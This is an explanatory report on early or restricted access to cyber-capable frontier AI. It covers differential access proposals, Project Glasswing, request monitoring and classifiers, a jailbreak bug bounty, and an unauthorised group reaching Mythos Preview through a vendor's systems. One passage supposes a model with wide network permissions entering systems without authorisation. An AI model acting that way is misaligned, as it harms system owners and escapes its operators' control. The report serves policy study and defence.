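# Giving defenders and public institutions early access to frontier AI

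## Why some want defenders to get new AI models first

Some companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, now give certain models to selected users before the public. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Such early access is meant to let defenders, the people who protect computer systems or the public from attack, fix weaknesses before attackers have comparable tools. Governments and testing institutes also receive models early, partly for other reasons.

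A hospital might keep its patient records in a program bought from a software company. If the program has a mistake that lets an outsider in without a password, that mistake is a vulnerability, and it is a zero-day as long as the software company does not know about it. An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability, such as a short script that gets past the login page. A patch is a change to the program that removes the mistake, and it protects only the hospitals that install it.

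Now suppose that an AI model can read the program and find the mistake in an afternoon. It would find the same mistake for the software company or for a criminal, so the outcome depends on who runs it first. If the company does, it writes a patch, the hospital installs it, and a criminal who runs the model a month later can't use the mistake to break in. If the criminal does, the hospital may lose its records before the company knows about the problem.

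Security researchers already have a way to give defenders a head start. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes it after an agreed delay, so that a patch can be ready by the time attackers read about it. Early access applies the same principle to AI models that can find flaws, by giving them to defenders first.

Better-behaved AI would not remove the need to give defenders early access. Much safety research tries to produce intent-aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what its user or operator wants. Even if that research succeeded completely, a criminal could use an intent-aligned model to find and exploit software flaws, just as a software company could use one to find and fix them. The model's obedience would, if anything, make it more useful to the criminal.

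Developers add safeguards, such as refusals, automatic filters and monitoring, to limit what a model will do. But a criminal and a software company can both ask a model to "find the flaw in this login page", and a refusal that stops the criminal also stops the company. A developer who cannot tell such requests apart by their wording may still be able to check who the users are and what systems they look after. The developer could then give the checked users access first, perhaps with fewer safeguards. Alternatively, it could release the model to everyone at once and hope that defenders are quicker, or release it to nobody.

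### The argument and what would count against it

The case for letting defenders go first comes to five premises:

1. The capability is dual-use: a defender can do about as much with it as an attacker can.
2. It will spread, so attackers will before long have something comparable.
3. Defenders can turn time into protection that lasts after attackers catch up.
4. The developer can control access for a while.
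5. The model does what its user intends.

If all five claims are true, defenders who get the model early end up safer than they would if everyone got it at the same time. But these are empirical claims, and any of them could be false.

The dual-use premise, that the same capability helps both attackers and defenders, holds better in software than in most fields. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a 2026 policy analysis, describes AI discovery of flaws as almost as useful for patching at scale as for hacking, and warns that other kinds of risk may need other responses. But finding a flaw, exploiting it and patching it are separate jobs, and a model may be much better at one than at another. Historically, attackers exploited only 5 to 6 per cent of discovered vulnerabilities, by Just Security's figures, and writing the exploits took experts a good deal of time. Schneier on Security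 reported that Mythos Preview turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. A model that could only find flaws would be fairly safe to share, but one that wrote exploits in minutes and left the patching to a few volunteers would favour attackers even if both sides had it. The number of flaws defenders have patched, and how long the patching took, is therefore much better evidence for the premise than the number of flaws found.

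Writers largely agree that AI capabilities spread to more people over time, but they disagree about how fast. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner wrote in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that a task requiring a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered a rule of thumb in *d/acc* (2025) of about five years from supercomputer to laptop. Just Security gives a much shorter interval because Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American frontier models within months, partly by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's output. The first two estimates concern how soon a lone criminal could run a capability on their own hardware, while the third concerns how soon a well-funded company can build a comparable model.

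A head start is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a comparable one. It ends at the latest when an open-weight model can do what the restricted model does, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters and its developer cannot control who uses it. Defenders will have had little time to use their head start if this happens within weeks. If it never happens, there would be no hurry, and permanently restricting the model might work better than giving defenders a head start.

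A repaired flaw generally stays repaired, which supports the premise about lasting protection, but many repairs never reach the machines that need them. Just Security notes that organisations have for years installed patches weeks to months after their release, while the time from discovery to exploitation can now be minutes or hours. Schools, hospitals and utilities often cannot afford good defences, and some run old systems for which no patches exist. The hospital in the example could easily be one of them, in which case the software company's early access would not help it. Programmers also keep writing new code with new mistakes, and a later model may find mistakes an earlier one missed, so defenders may need a new head start with each generation of models. The share of affected machines that had the patch when attackers got a comparable model is better evidence of protection than the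 number of patches written, which will overstate it.

The case for giving defenders new models first assumes that developers can control access, which depends partly on whether there is a bottleneck to control. Nuclear non-proliferation was enforceable to a degree because weapons depend on enriched uranium, though it still took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. A finished AI model, by contrast, is a file, and a thief who copies it has the whole model. Intruders can also use someone else's login instead of stealing the file. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. Developers also widen access deliberately as they come to trust their safeguards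 or want more customers. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced wider access to Mythos Preview's successor. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on thefts, the use of other people's accounts and how long access stays restricted. A single leak does not necessarily defeat the argument, which requires control for only a few months.

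The last premise, that the model does what its user intends, gets the least attention in writing about early access. Toner explicitly limits her argument to people who misuse AI, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation can protect societies from machines more capable than themselves. Yet security teams often give a model wide permissions inside a live network, with some of its usual limits removed, so a model that pursued something other than its task could be dangerous there. Incidents in which a model doing security work for a legitimate user entered systems without authorization would be strong evidence against the premise.

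### Where the idea comes from

The idea of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones predates current AI models. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if a technology has large commercial potential, somebody will probably build it despite a ban, and that for a technology such as self-replicating machines, a single breach could be fatal. He thought people have more influence over how fast and in what order technologies are developed than over whether they are developed. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had offensive capabilities. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he offered this approach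 as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

Bostrom was ranking technologies by which should come first, such as vaccines before biological weapons. That approach doesn't work for a model that finds software flaws, because the same model can help both defenders and attackers. He did consider advances that help offence and defence equally, and called them neutral for security unless they come from "countries we identify as responsible", which then gain a lead over their potential enemies. Early access for defenders depends on a very similar exception. It concerns who should have a technology first, whereas Bostrom mostly asked which technology should come first, and it requires somebody to decide who is responsible. Bostrom was prepared to place considerable trust in leading powers. He wrote that if a dangerous form of nanotechnology were about to spread, a coalition of states should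 restrict it until countermeasures were ready and, as a last resort, use force against states that refused.

Twenty years later Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, described a milder mechanism in *Structured access* (2022). The developer keeps the AI system on machines it controls, and users have controlled, arm's-length interactions with it, typically over the internet. The developer has to both limit what people may do with the system and prevent them from getting round those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Open release gives up the second kind of control, since anyone who has the parameters can train the refusals away. Structured access, by contrast, lets a developer vet its users and give some of them more access than others. Most of what companies now call trusted access applies this idea by giving vetted users a more capable or less restricted model. A later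 proposal, differential access, turned the idea into a scheme with three levels of restriction.

Shevlane wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible while people went on using the safe ones. His arrangement has no set end date, and the developer controls it throughout. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin objects to this kind of control, complaining that too many plans for saving the world give a few people "extreme and opaque power" and trust them not to abuse it. His alternative is "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and the acc for acceleration. He wants people to speed up the development of technologies that make defence easier for everybody, such as better air filtering or more secure phones. He often cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay free without a strong central ruler.

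While writing that essay, Buterin also ran polls asking whether, if a technology were too dangerous for anyone to use freely, people would rather have one party monopolise it or have everyone wait ten years. A large majority chose the delay on three platforms and with three different candidates for the monopolist. His followers are not a representative sample of the public, so the result is weak evidence of wider opinion. Early access falls somewhere between the two options, as a short monopoly that its holders promise to end.

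By 2025 Buterin wanted safety that does not assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", and he thought central authority was often itself a source of risk. He expected governments to exempt their own militaries, and the companies that work closely with them, from safety rules by default. He was willing to consider one strong restriction, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. His preferred version would require industrial AI chips to get weekly signatures from three international bodies, and nobody could authorise one machine without authorising them all. Early access authorises some users and not others, so by Buterin's standard it looks like the wrong sort of restriction, even if the companies given access are sensibly chosen.

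Buterin's own remedy for software doesn't require a list of who gets early access. In May 2026, as Bankless reported, he argued that AI should help programmers with formal verification, which uses machine-checkable mathematical proofs to show that a program behaves as intended. A proof that a hospital's login page turns away everyone without a password is of no use to an attacker, so there is little reason to restrict the tools that produce it. Where such proofs are available, they would be a better defence than a head start. But most existing software has none, and until it does, someone still has to decide who may use a model that writes exploits. Releasing the model to everyone is also a decision, and it gives criminals access at the same time as software companies.

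Toner comes closest to reconciling the two camps. She builds on a line of thought that Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues began in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They observed that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They urged complementary work on adaptation, meaning reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent.

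Toner calls the time available for this work the "adaptation buffer", the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. Her argument depends on the difference between the frontier and a fixed level of capability. Training the best model costs more every year, so a government can watch the few who do it. But reaching a fixed level, such as the one at which a model helps a novice attack a power grid, costs less every year, and trying to stop everyone from reaching it means watching more and more people. She compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

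So she supports a delay of limited length but opposes indefinite restriction, which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had defended that year with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. She is less suspicious of gatekeepers than Buterin is. Companies keep their newest models private, and open equivalents follow months or years later, which she thinks usefully slows the spread of new capabilities. They agree that any restriction can only delay that spread, and Buterin calls his own proposals stopgaps, but they disagree about who should be allowed to have the capabilities in the meantime.

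Toner also wants defenders to do more than run the new model. Her examples for cybersecurity include teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what is coming and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biosecurity, she lists stockpiling protective equipment and checking who orders synthetic DNA. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers the lists as a sketch. Toner thinks using a newer model to defeat an older one's attacks can work to some extent in some cases, but her lists show that defense involves more than this common picture suggests. She also concedes that the buffer may be too short, for instance if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

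### Four kinds of early access

People use "early access" for several arrangements, and the argument above supports them to very different degrees.

Access for testing lets an outside body measure a model's dangers. Just Security reports that the British government's AI institute tested Mythos Preview and judged its cyber capabilities a "step up" on those of other frontier models, and that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with several developers to evaluate models before release. A developer may respond to the results by delaying a release or strengthening its safeguards, but testing does not repair anyone's software.

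The five premises are about access for use in defence. A software maker or a hospital's security team gets the model early to do its own protective work, and the benefit depends on how much of that work it finishes before the head start ends.

A ministry may also want the newest model for ordinary government work, such as drafting letters, translating documents or analysing intelligence. There may be good reasons to allow this, but the argument for giving defenders a head start doesn't apply, because this work doesn't fix vulnerabilities. Some agencies both defend their own country's networks and break into those of other countries, so they can use the same access for defence and attack. The fear that a small group could use exclusive models to seize power applies most strongly here.

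A developer can also keep the model to itself, run it on other people's software, and report the flaws to the makers under coordinated disclosure. It then doesn't have to vet outside users, and nobody can get to the model with a borrowed login, although the findings have to stay secret until the patches are out. But the makers depend on the developer's choices. Its staff decide whose code to search first and can search only code they can see, and a hospital supplier that wants its login page checked has to ask them.

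## The differential access proposal

A developer that wants to give defenders a head start still has to decide how dangerous its new model is, which defenders should get it and what they may do with it. In May 2025, Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Asymmetry by Design*, which sets out a procedure for making those decisions. It calls the aim differential access, which means shaping who can use an AI capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The UK AI Security Institute supported the work, which covers only cybersecurity.

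The authors argue that developers look mainly at how criminals might misuse a capability and rarely check whether important defenders could use it safely. Attackers can get around a model's refusal by running an open-weight model slightly behind the frontier or stealing a frontier model, and a hostile state can build its own. The authors call the result an "offensive overhang", in which defenders face attacks made with tools they were not allowed to use.

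### Three degrees of restriction

The least restrictive approach, Promote Access, is for low-risk capabilities. The developer releases the model widely, perhaps with open weights, and encourages defenders to adopt it through discounts, technical help or early previews. In 2025 the authors thought this approach suited many of the capabilities then available.

The Manage Access approach, meant for medium risks, sorts users into tiers. In the paper's sample scheme, the makers of major operating systems and security products get the full model with minimal safeguards, which will even automate plainly malicious operations for them. Vetted researchers and smaller security firms get a version that will write a demonstration exploit but won't plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets a version with safeguards against both uses.

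Deny by Default is for capabilities that would give a small criminal group the powers of a state, or that would find and exploit flaws too fast for coordinated disclosure to work. Only a few defenders get access, after background checks and under continuous monitoring. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments can use the model.

Even when a developer trusts almost nobody with a model, the proposal calls for defenders to benefit first. Locking the model away leaves existing software flaws unrepaired, and a hostile state that builds a comparable model a year later will find them. The developer can search other people's software for flaws itself. It can also stage an attack on a company's network as sophisticated as a state's and explain what got through. The proposal acknowledges that such testing requires access to sensitive systems, and that a company may fear an intelligence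 agency running the service would keep the flaws secret for its own use.

### The procedure for a developer

The first step is to judge the risk. Real-world risk depends on things a developer can barely estimate, such as how quickly attackers and defenders will adopt the tool, so the proposal uses the model's skill as a stand-in. Skill is rated on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no skill) through 3 (a practitioner with three to ten years' experience) to 6 (a well-resourced state). The developer scores the model separately in areas such as reconnaissance and exploit-writing, then uses the highest score as the overall rating.

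The score should also account for how much users can improve a model's performance. On one set of hacking exercises, researchers who gave models better prompts and ordinary software tools reached 95 per cent, while earlier attempts had reached at most 72 per cent.

Next, the developer sets a goal specific enough to narrow down who should get access. A goal of reducing flaws in open-source software leaves thousands of candidates, whereas catching flaws while programmers are still writing the code narrows the candidates to those programmers and the companies that make their tools.

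The developer then sorts defenders by criticality, meaning how much other people depend on them, and by maturity, meaning whether they could keep the model secure and put it to use. The authors give priority to three groups:

- Keystone Defenders are both critical and mature. Examples are Apple, Microsoft, large cloud companies and national cybersecurity agencies.
- Low-Maturity Critical Actors, such as many power and water companies, matter a great deal but lack the staff or systems to use the model well.
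- Force Multipliers, such as independent security researchers and universities, are skilled but less critical. They come after the other two groups, and because they are numerous and hard to oversee, they would be among the first to lose access if a model became more dangerous.

All defenders have to meet a baseline, which includes no history of malicious behaviour and some way of overseeing how staff use the model. They are sorted by criticality and maturity, which measure how well a body could defend, so an agency that also attacks can score highly on both. The paper names the US National Security Agency as a Keystone Defender, but a footnote mentions that the agency exploited one flaw from at least 2012 until the flaw became public in 2017.

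Once the developer has the score, the goal and the list of defenders, it chooses an approach. It can combine approaches, promoting a model to one group while denying it to another.

The last two steps put the choice into effect through contracts, policies and technical controls. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a standard early-access period, for example 90 days in which major software makers can search their own code. Licences can let a developer track what customers build with the model, and access can expire when a job is done. On the technical side, users prove their identity and log in with hardware keys or, for the riskiest models, work at secured terminals. Filters can block requests for exploits unless the user has authorisation. A developer can also offer a narrower model with only cyber skills, so that someone who steals a login doesn't also get help with biological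 weapons.

Monitoring is difficult because a security firm's requests to the model may describe its clients' weaknesses, which the firm has good reason to keep private. The authors point out that competing developers could win such customers by recording less. They suggest encryption methods that would let a developer analyse usage without seeing the underlying data, but a developer that monitored more strictly than its competitors would still lose business.

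### An invented capability

In a hypothetical example, a new model can read the hospital-records program from the earlier example, find mistakes in its login page and write a rough demonstration of each. The model scores 3, and no open-weight model can do the same.

The developer wants the five most widely used hospital-records programs repaired before the model's general release. The five companies that make them are critical and mature, so under Manage Access they get the full model for 90 days, with contracts that limit its use to their own code. Researchers who pass an identity check get a version that finds flaws but refuses to attack a live system. Hospitals are critical but mostly can't run such a tool, so they get patches and some help from their suppliers in installing them.

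Then a tester connects the model to ordinary hacking tools and finds that it can write a program that spreads from hospital to hospital without human direction. That is state-level skill, so the score rises to 5. The model is no better at finding login mistakes than it was last week, but access depends on the highest score, so the developer moves to Deny by Default. It withdraws the researchers' access, runs the model on the five companies' code itself and sends them the results. If the researchers were also checking smaller programs that the five companies don't make, nobody is checking those now.

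The case of the model that scored 3 changes if somebody publishes an open-weight model in week six that finds the same login flaws. The head start is then over, and the developer's restrictions mainly hold back defenders. Under the proposal, a developer in this position may prefer Promote Access. It would open the tool to every supplier and researcher, cut the price and press hospitals to install the patches that already exist.

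The right choice is less clear if the open-weight model matches the version that scored 5. The score favors Deny by Default, but attackers would already have the capability, which favors Promote Access. The second consideration seems the better guide, because a restriction is only useful if it denies attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Some identity checks might still be worth keeping, since a criminal without much skill or hardware may find a hosted service easier to use than a downloaded model.

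### Who should make the rules

In the invented case the developer picked five companies, and a sixth whose program runs in two hundred hospitals would have nobody to appeal to. Four Comcast employees object to this kind of private decision in a paper for Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme. They worry that no single company knows what software every sector runs, and that unexplained choices hand some firms an advantage over their competitors. They propose a public process called Responsible Advanced Access, which would have to answer five questions:

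1. Who is eligible? They favour organisations whose disruption would harm national security, the economy or public safety, or whose technology would let them make especially useful findings.
2. What must participants do in return? They should handle the model securely, test in a structured way and share what they learn.
3. In what order does access widen? It should grow in phases, so that repairs can begin before the capability spreads.
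4. Who convenes and coordinates? They suggest existing US advisory committees and sector councils.
5. Who defines the rules, including what counts as misuse and what happens to those who commit it?

IAPS answers the first three questions in detail. It leaves the other two largely to the developer, but it asks developers to be open about how they choose and accepts that an independent body could vet applicants, especially those that compete with the developer.

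The Comcast paper uses coordinated disclosure as its precedent. Before that practice became normal, researchers sometimes published software flaws without warning, and software makers sometimes tried to silence them. Shared rules made both sides more predictable. But coordinated disclosure is simpler than differential access, because whoever finds a flaw in a program knows to tell its maker, while a developer with a general-purpose model has to choose among thousands of deserving defenders. Public criteria would make it easier to challenge the developer's choices, but choosing well would still be almost as hard.

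Their employer, Comcast, also has a stake in who gets access, because a rule based on national consequences would favour a network operator of its size. Comcast took part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partner programme for Mythos Preview, according to RSA Conference's *Rethinking Cyber Risk in the Age of Frontier AI* (2026). BSA (2026), a software industry group, has also called for a "structured and predictable process" for trusted defenders, and its members would be obvious candidates.

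### What access leaves undone

The think tank asked more of government as developers began running actual differential access schemes. After the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* asked officials to evaluate models' cyber capabilities, fund defensive research, publish guidance on access controls, reward developers who support strategically important defenders, and help those defenders adopt the tools. Under these proposals, developers would still have decided who got which model.

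By 2026 Anthropic had Project Glasswing and OpenAI had a tiered programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, call both useful but too narrow. Developers can't see the classified intelligence that shows which systems are under threat. Their programmes concentrate on finding flaws, but a hospital that runs all day can't stop its machines to install every patch. Mythos also costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a defender with thousands of systems to watch may need a cheaper one.

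The proposal calls for the US government to negotiate its own access agreements, covering future models and cheaper ones as well as today's best. The government would also repair the software it wrote or commissioned for itself, which no commercial partner is responsible for. Finally, the proposal calls for standards and trials of automated defence, including AI systems that recommend other protective measures when an operator can't install a patch.

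In *Beyond Glasswing*, a June article for Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that restricted release does little good unless people use the time it provides. They note that they had proposed a "rapid response force" a year earlier, made up of companies such as Apple and CrowdStrike, both of which became Glasswing partners. Yet they compare such a programme to a lockdown. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years but left many of its elderly unvaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when it reopened. They estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, and they want three kinds of work done in that time.

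The proposal starts with triage, which means choosing whom to help first. A government could start with the security and cloud companies that serve the most customers, or with the water and power systems whose failure would do the most damage. The next step is translation, which means turning a model into a tool that a waterworks can run, after testing it on a digital copy of the plant's control system. The proposal cites a US health research programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment and software. The last step, distribution, would involve sending engineers to install the tools and work alongside staff.

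Ee and Kraprayoon expect the market to do little of this. Hospitals, ports and utilities are a small and fragmented group of customers for security firms, and they compete with banks for the same scarce staff. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want a government-backed effort modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped Covid vaccines into production. They acknowledge that restricting a model has drawbacks even when the time is well spent, because it delays useful products and makes it hard for outsiders to check a developer's claims about what the model can do.

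*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, published in mid-2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, focuses on the networks that need defending. Carol Kuntz and Lauryn Williams want organisations to monitor constantly for flaws and attacks, largely with AI, and to repair what they find before an attacker can use it. They want Congress to require this or at least reward it, and to fund those who would otherwise lag: volunteers who maintain open-source software, small businesses and local utilities. Federal agencies would also stop buying software that falls below a regularly updated security standard. Kuntz and Williams concede that the best results for AI-enabled defence still come from pilots and controlled settings. Google's charitable arm funded their work, and they suggest that Glasswing companies, which include Google, help write the standard.

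The CSIS proposal also supports a 30-day government review of new models before release, on the condition that agencies that learn of zero-days during the review do not keep them for spying, because a rival would probably find the same flaws within months. *Asymmetry by Design* is less strict, since it would let the owner of a powerful model hold back a flaw where national security interests are at play. The CSIS rule fits the purpose of a head start much better. However, thirty days will not be enough for the repairs. Amy Robertson, an engineer at the research organisation MITRE, said it might be enough to identify some of the worst problems but not to prepare defenders for them, as Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* reported in June 2026.

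### Can a developer judge the risk in time?

The procedure begins with a score, which the developer may get wrong. Kuntz and Williams explain that a new model's overall ability rises fairly predictably with the resources used to train it, while particular skills may jump or barely improve. Experts have no agreed way to predict which skills will jump. The IAPS paper accepts much of this and says that a developer under competitive pressure may not know everything its model can do when it first offers access.

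They propose going by the highest score, reassessing regularly and having a team ready to suspend access at short notice. They add that early access can improve the estimate, because working security professionals may find abilities that a hurried test team missed. That is probably true, but it means the first outside users are handling a model whose dangers nobody has fully measured, which is a reason to keep the first group small.

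But a developer that has published the weights under Promote Access can't suspend access if it later discovers that the model has a dangerous skill. When the score is uncertain, it is therefore sensible to start with strict limits and loosen them later, even though some defenders will wait longer than necessary.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, tells firms in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to weigh the benefits to defenders as well as the risks. But the IAPS paper notes that existing tests mostly measure attacking skill, and it calls for matching tests of defensive skill. Until those exist, developers can quantify how much a model might help attackers but have to guess how much it would help defenders.

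### Can weak defenders use what they get?

Jaya Baloo, a security executive at Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restricting models can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. A hospital without a security team would struggle even with full access. Under the original IAPS proposal, a supplier such as a records company or managed security firm would use the model, and all of its customers would benefit.

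That works for mistakes in the supplier's own product, provided that customers install the patch. But the proposal's own examples show how much this leaves out. It covers five well-known attacks on infrastructure and attributes all of them mainly to misconfiguration, meaning that somebody had set up a system badly. In three of them, the attackers used no major software flaw. At Colonial Pipeline, the American fuel company attacked in 2021, the remote login had no second identity check, which a better flaw-finding model at a software company would not have changed.

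Five selected examples can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that operators of this kind need different help. The authors recommend tools that track every device on a network and flag unusual traffic. They also say that ordinary measures, such as a second identity check, will stay valuable however good AI becomes.

The later answer, from Ee and Kraprayoon, is to supply money and engineers. It deals with the objection more directly, but it is slow. They say that training skilled staff could take years, while they estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months. A software company can write and ship many patches in that time, but a water utility that starts looking for its first security engineer when a new model is announced will probably still be looking when attackers have something comparable.

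## Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's systems. They found that it could discover zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. In its safety assessment of the model, the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic explained that a general release could speed up attacks as well as defence. On 7 April it announced that it would give the model only to selected defenders in Project Glasswing.

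No rule required Anthropic to restrict access to the model. The company said the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, so the policy gave no test for when to end the restriction. In the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic itself would decide when those safeguards were good enough.

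### What the partners received and agreed to

Anthropic named eleven launch partners. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia make software, hardware or cloud services that much of the world relies on. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, JPMorganChase is a bank, and the Linux Foundation supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic chose partners because their code is widely used, and the differential access proposal would choose its Keystone Defenders on a similar basis.

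Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to stage attacks on their own systems. They would share lessons with one another "to the extent they're able", wording that lets a company avoid describing its weaknesses to a competitor. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

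It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations. Of the donations, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security bodies, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (chunks of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

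The credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations, although they probably cost Anthropic less than their face value because it was giving away its own service. Partners could spend them on writing patches as well as on finding flaws. But the volunteers who maintain much open-source software soon had more reports than they could handle. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that several maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed time to design patches. At that point, more money for maintainers might have done more good than more searching.

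Automatic detectors monitored partners' requests. Anthropic classed requests such as writing a computer worm as prohibited because it expected almost none to be innocent. It classed writing exploits as "high risk dual use" and searching for flaws as ordinary dual use, which is usually innocent. The detectors flagged these requests but did not block them, so that defenders could work without interruption. For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block prohibited requests and, in many or most cases, requests to write exploits.

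Glasswing therefore depended on choosing trustworthy partners and on detecting misuse after it happened. That is reasonable for fifty organisations with reputations to lose, but it offers little protection against an outsider who gains the same access.

### Unauthorised access through a vendor

A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to the model on the day it was announced and kept using it, though not for cybersecurity, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks after the launch. Bloomberg's source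 supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The group seems to have done no damage, but a criminal in the same position would have had two weeks' access to a model that blocked almost nothing, just as the defenders' head start began. Detectors for worms and exploits would also have found little to flag, because the group asked for neither. To keep a model restricted, a developer has to check who is using it as well as what they ask.

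Nothing in these reports suggests that the group copied the model itself, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. But vetting a company such as Microsoft does not mean vetting every contractor with a route into Anthropic's systems. Each new partner brings more staff, suppliers and logins, so giving more defenders access makes another leak more likely.

### Who the first circle left out

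Anthropic limited access to a small group for two main reasons. First, repairing widely used code protects everyone who runs it, so a few well-chosen organisations could in principle make billions of people safer. The second reason was a lack of safeguards. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had any strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It wanted the most important defenders to gain an "asymmetric advantage" before other developers caught up.

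One objection to Project Glasswing is that it left out most of the organisations with the weakest defences. Just Security expected schools, hospitals and utilities to move to cloud services run by the few companies with early access. This might well make them safer, but it would also make those companies responsible for much more of everyone's security. European governments asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security.

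Access to Mythos Preview was also commercially valuable. Axios' June article *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it, and argued that AI companies were helping to decide who could compete in the security industry. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had access that many rival security firms lacked.

On 2 June Anthropic partly answered these complaints by adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first group had underrepresented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The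 new members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting.

Anthropic selected them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A company whose records software runs in two hundred hospitals would probably fall well short of that number, even if those hospitals badly needed help. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations now had them, at most one in a thousand of that total.

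Starting with the largest software makers still seems right, because a hospital without a security team would have gained more from a repaired operating system than from access to the model. The eight-week wait for many suppliers of hospital and water-plant software is harder to justify. Vetting takes time, and the leak was a good reason for care, but these suppliers could have been searching their own code during those weeks, and their customers were the least able to protect themselves by other means.

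### General release and the June suspension

A week after this expansion, on 9 June, Anthropic released the same new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers checked each request. If a request concerned hacking, or most topics in biology and chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Opus 4.8 also handled requests that looked like attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic said these switches to Opus 4.8 happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Glasswing partners could move to Claude Mythos 5, which came without the cyber safeguards and cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

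Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the general release came less than three months after Anthropic had judged all existing safeguards insufficient. The interval was actually shorter, because as late as 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built robust enough safeguards. Anthropic was presumably finishing them at the time.

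Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on the new safeguards under a bug bounty, which pays people for the weaknesses they find. They found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of what the safeguards block, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers first, and it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to help catch them.

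Three days after the release, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop any foreign national, including its own employees, from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

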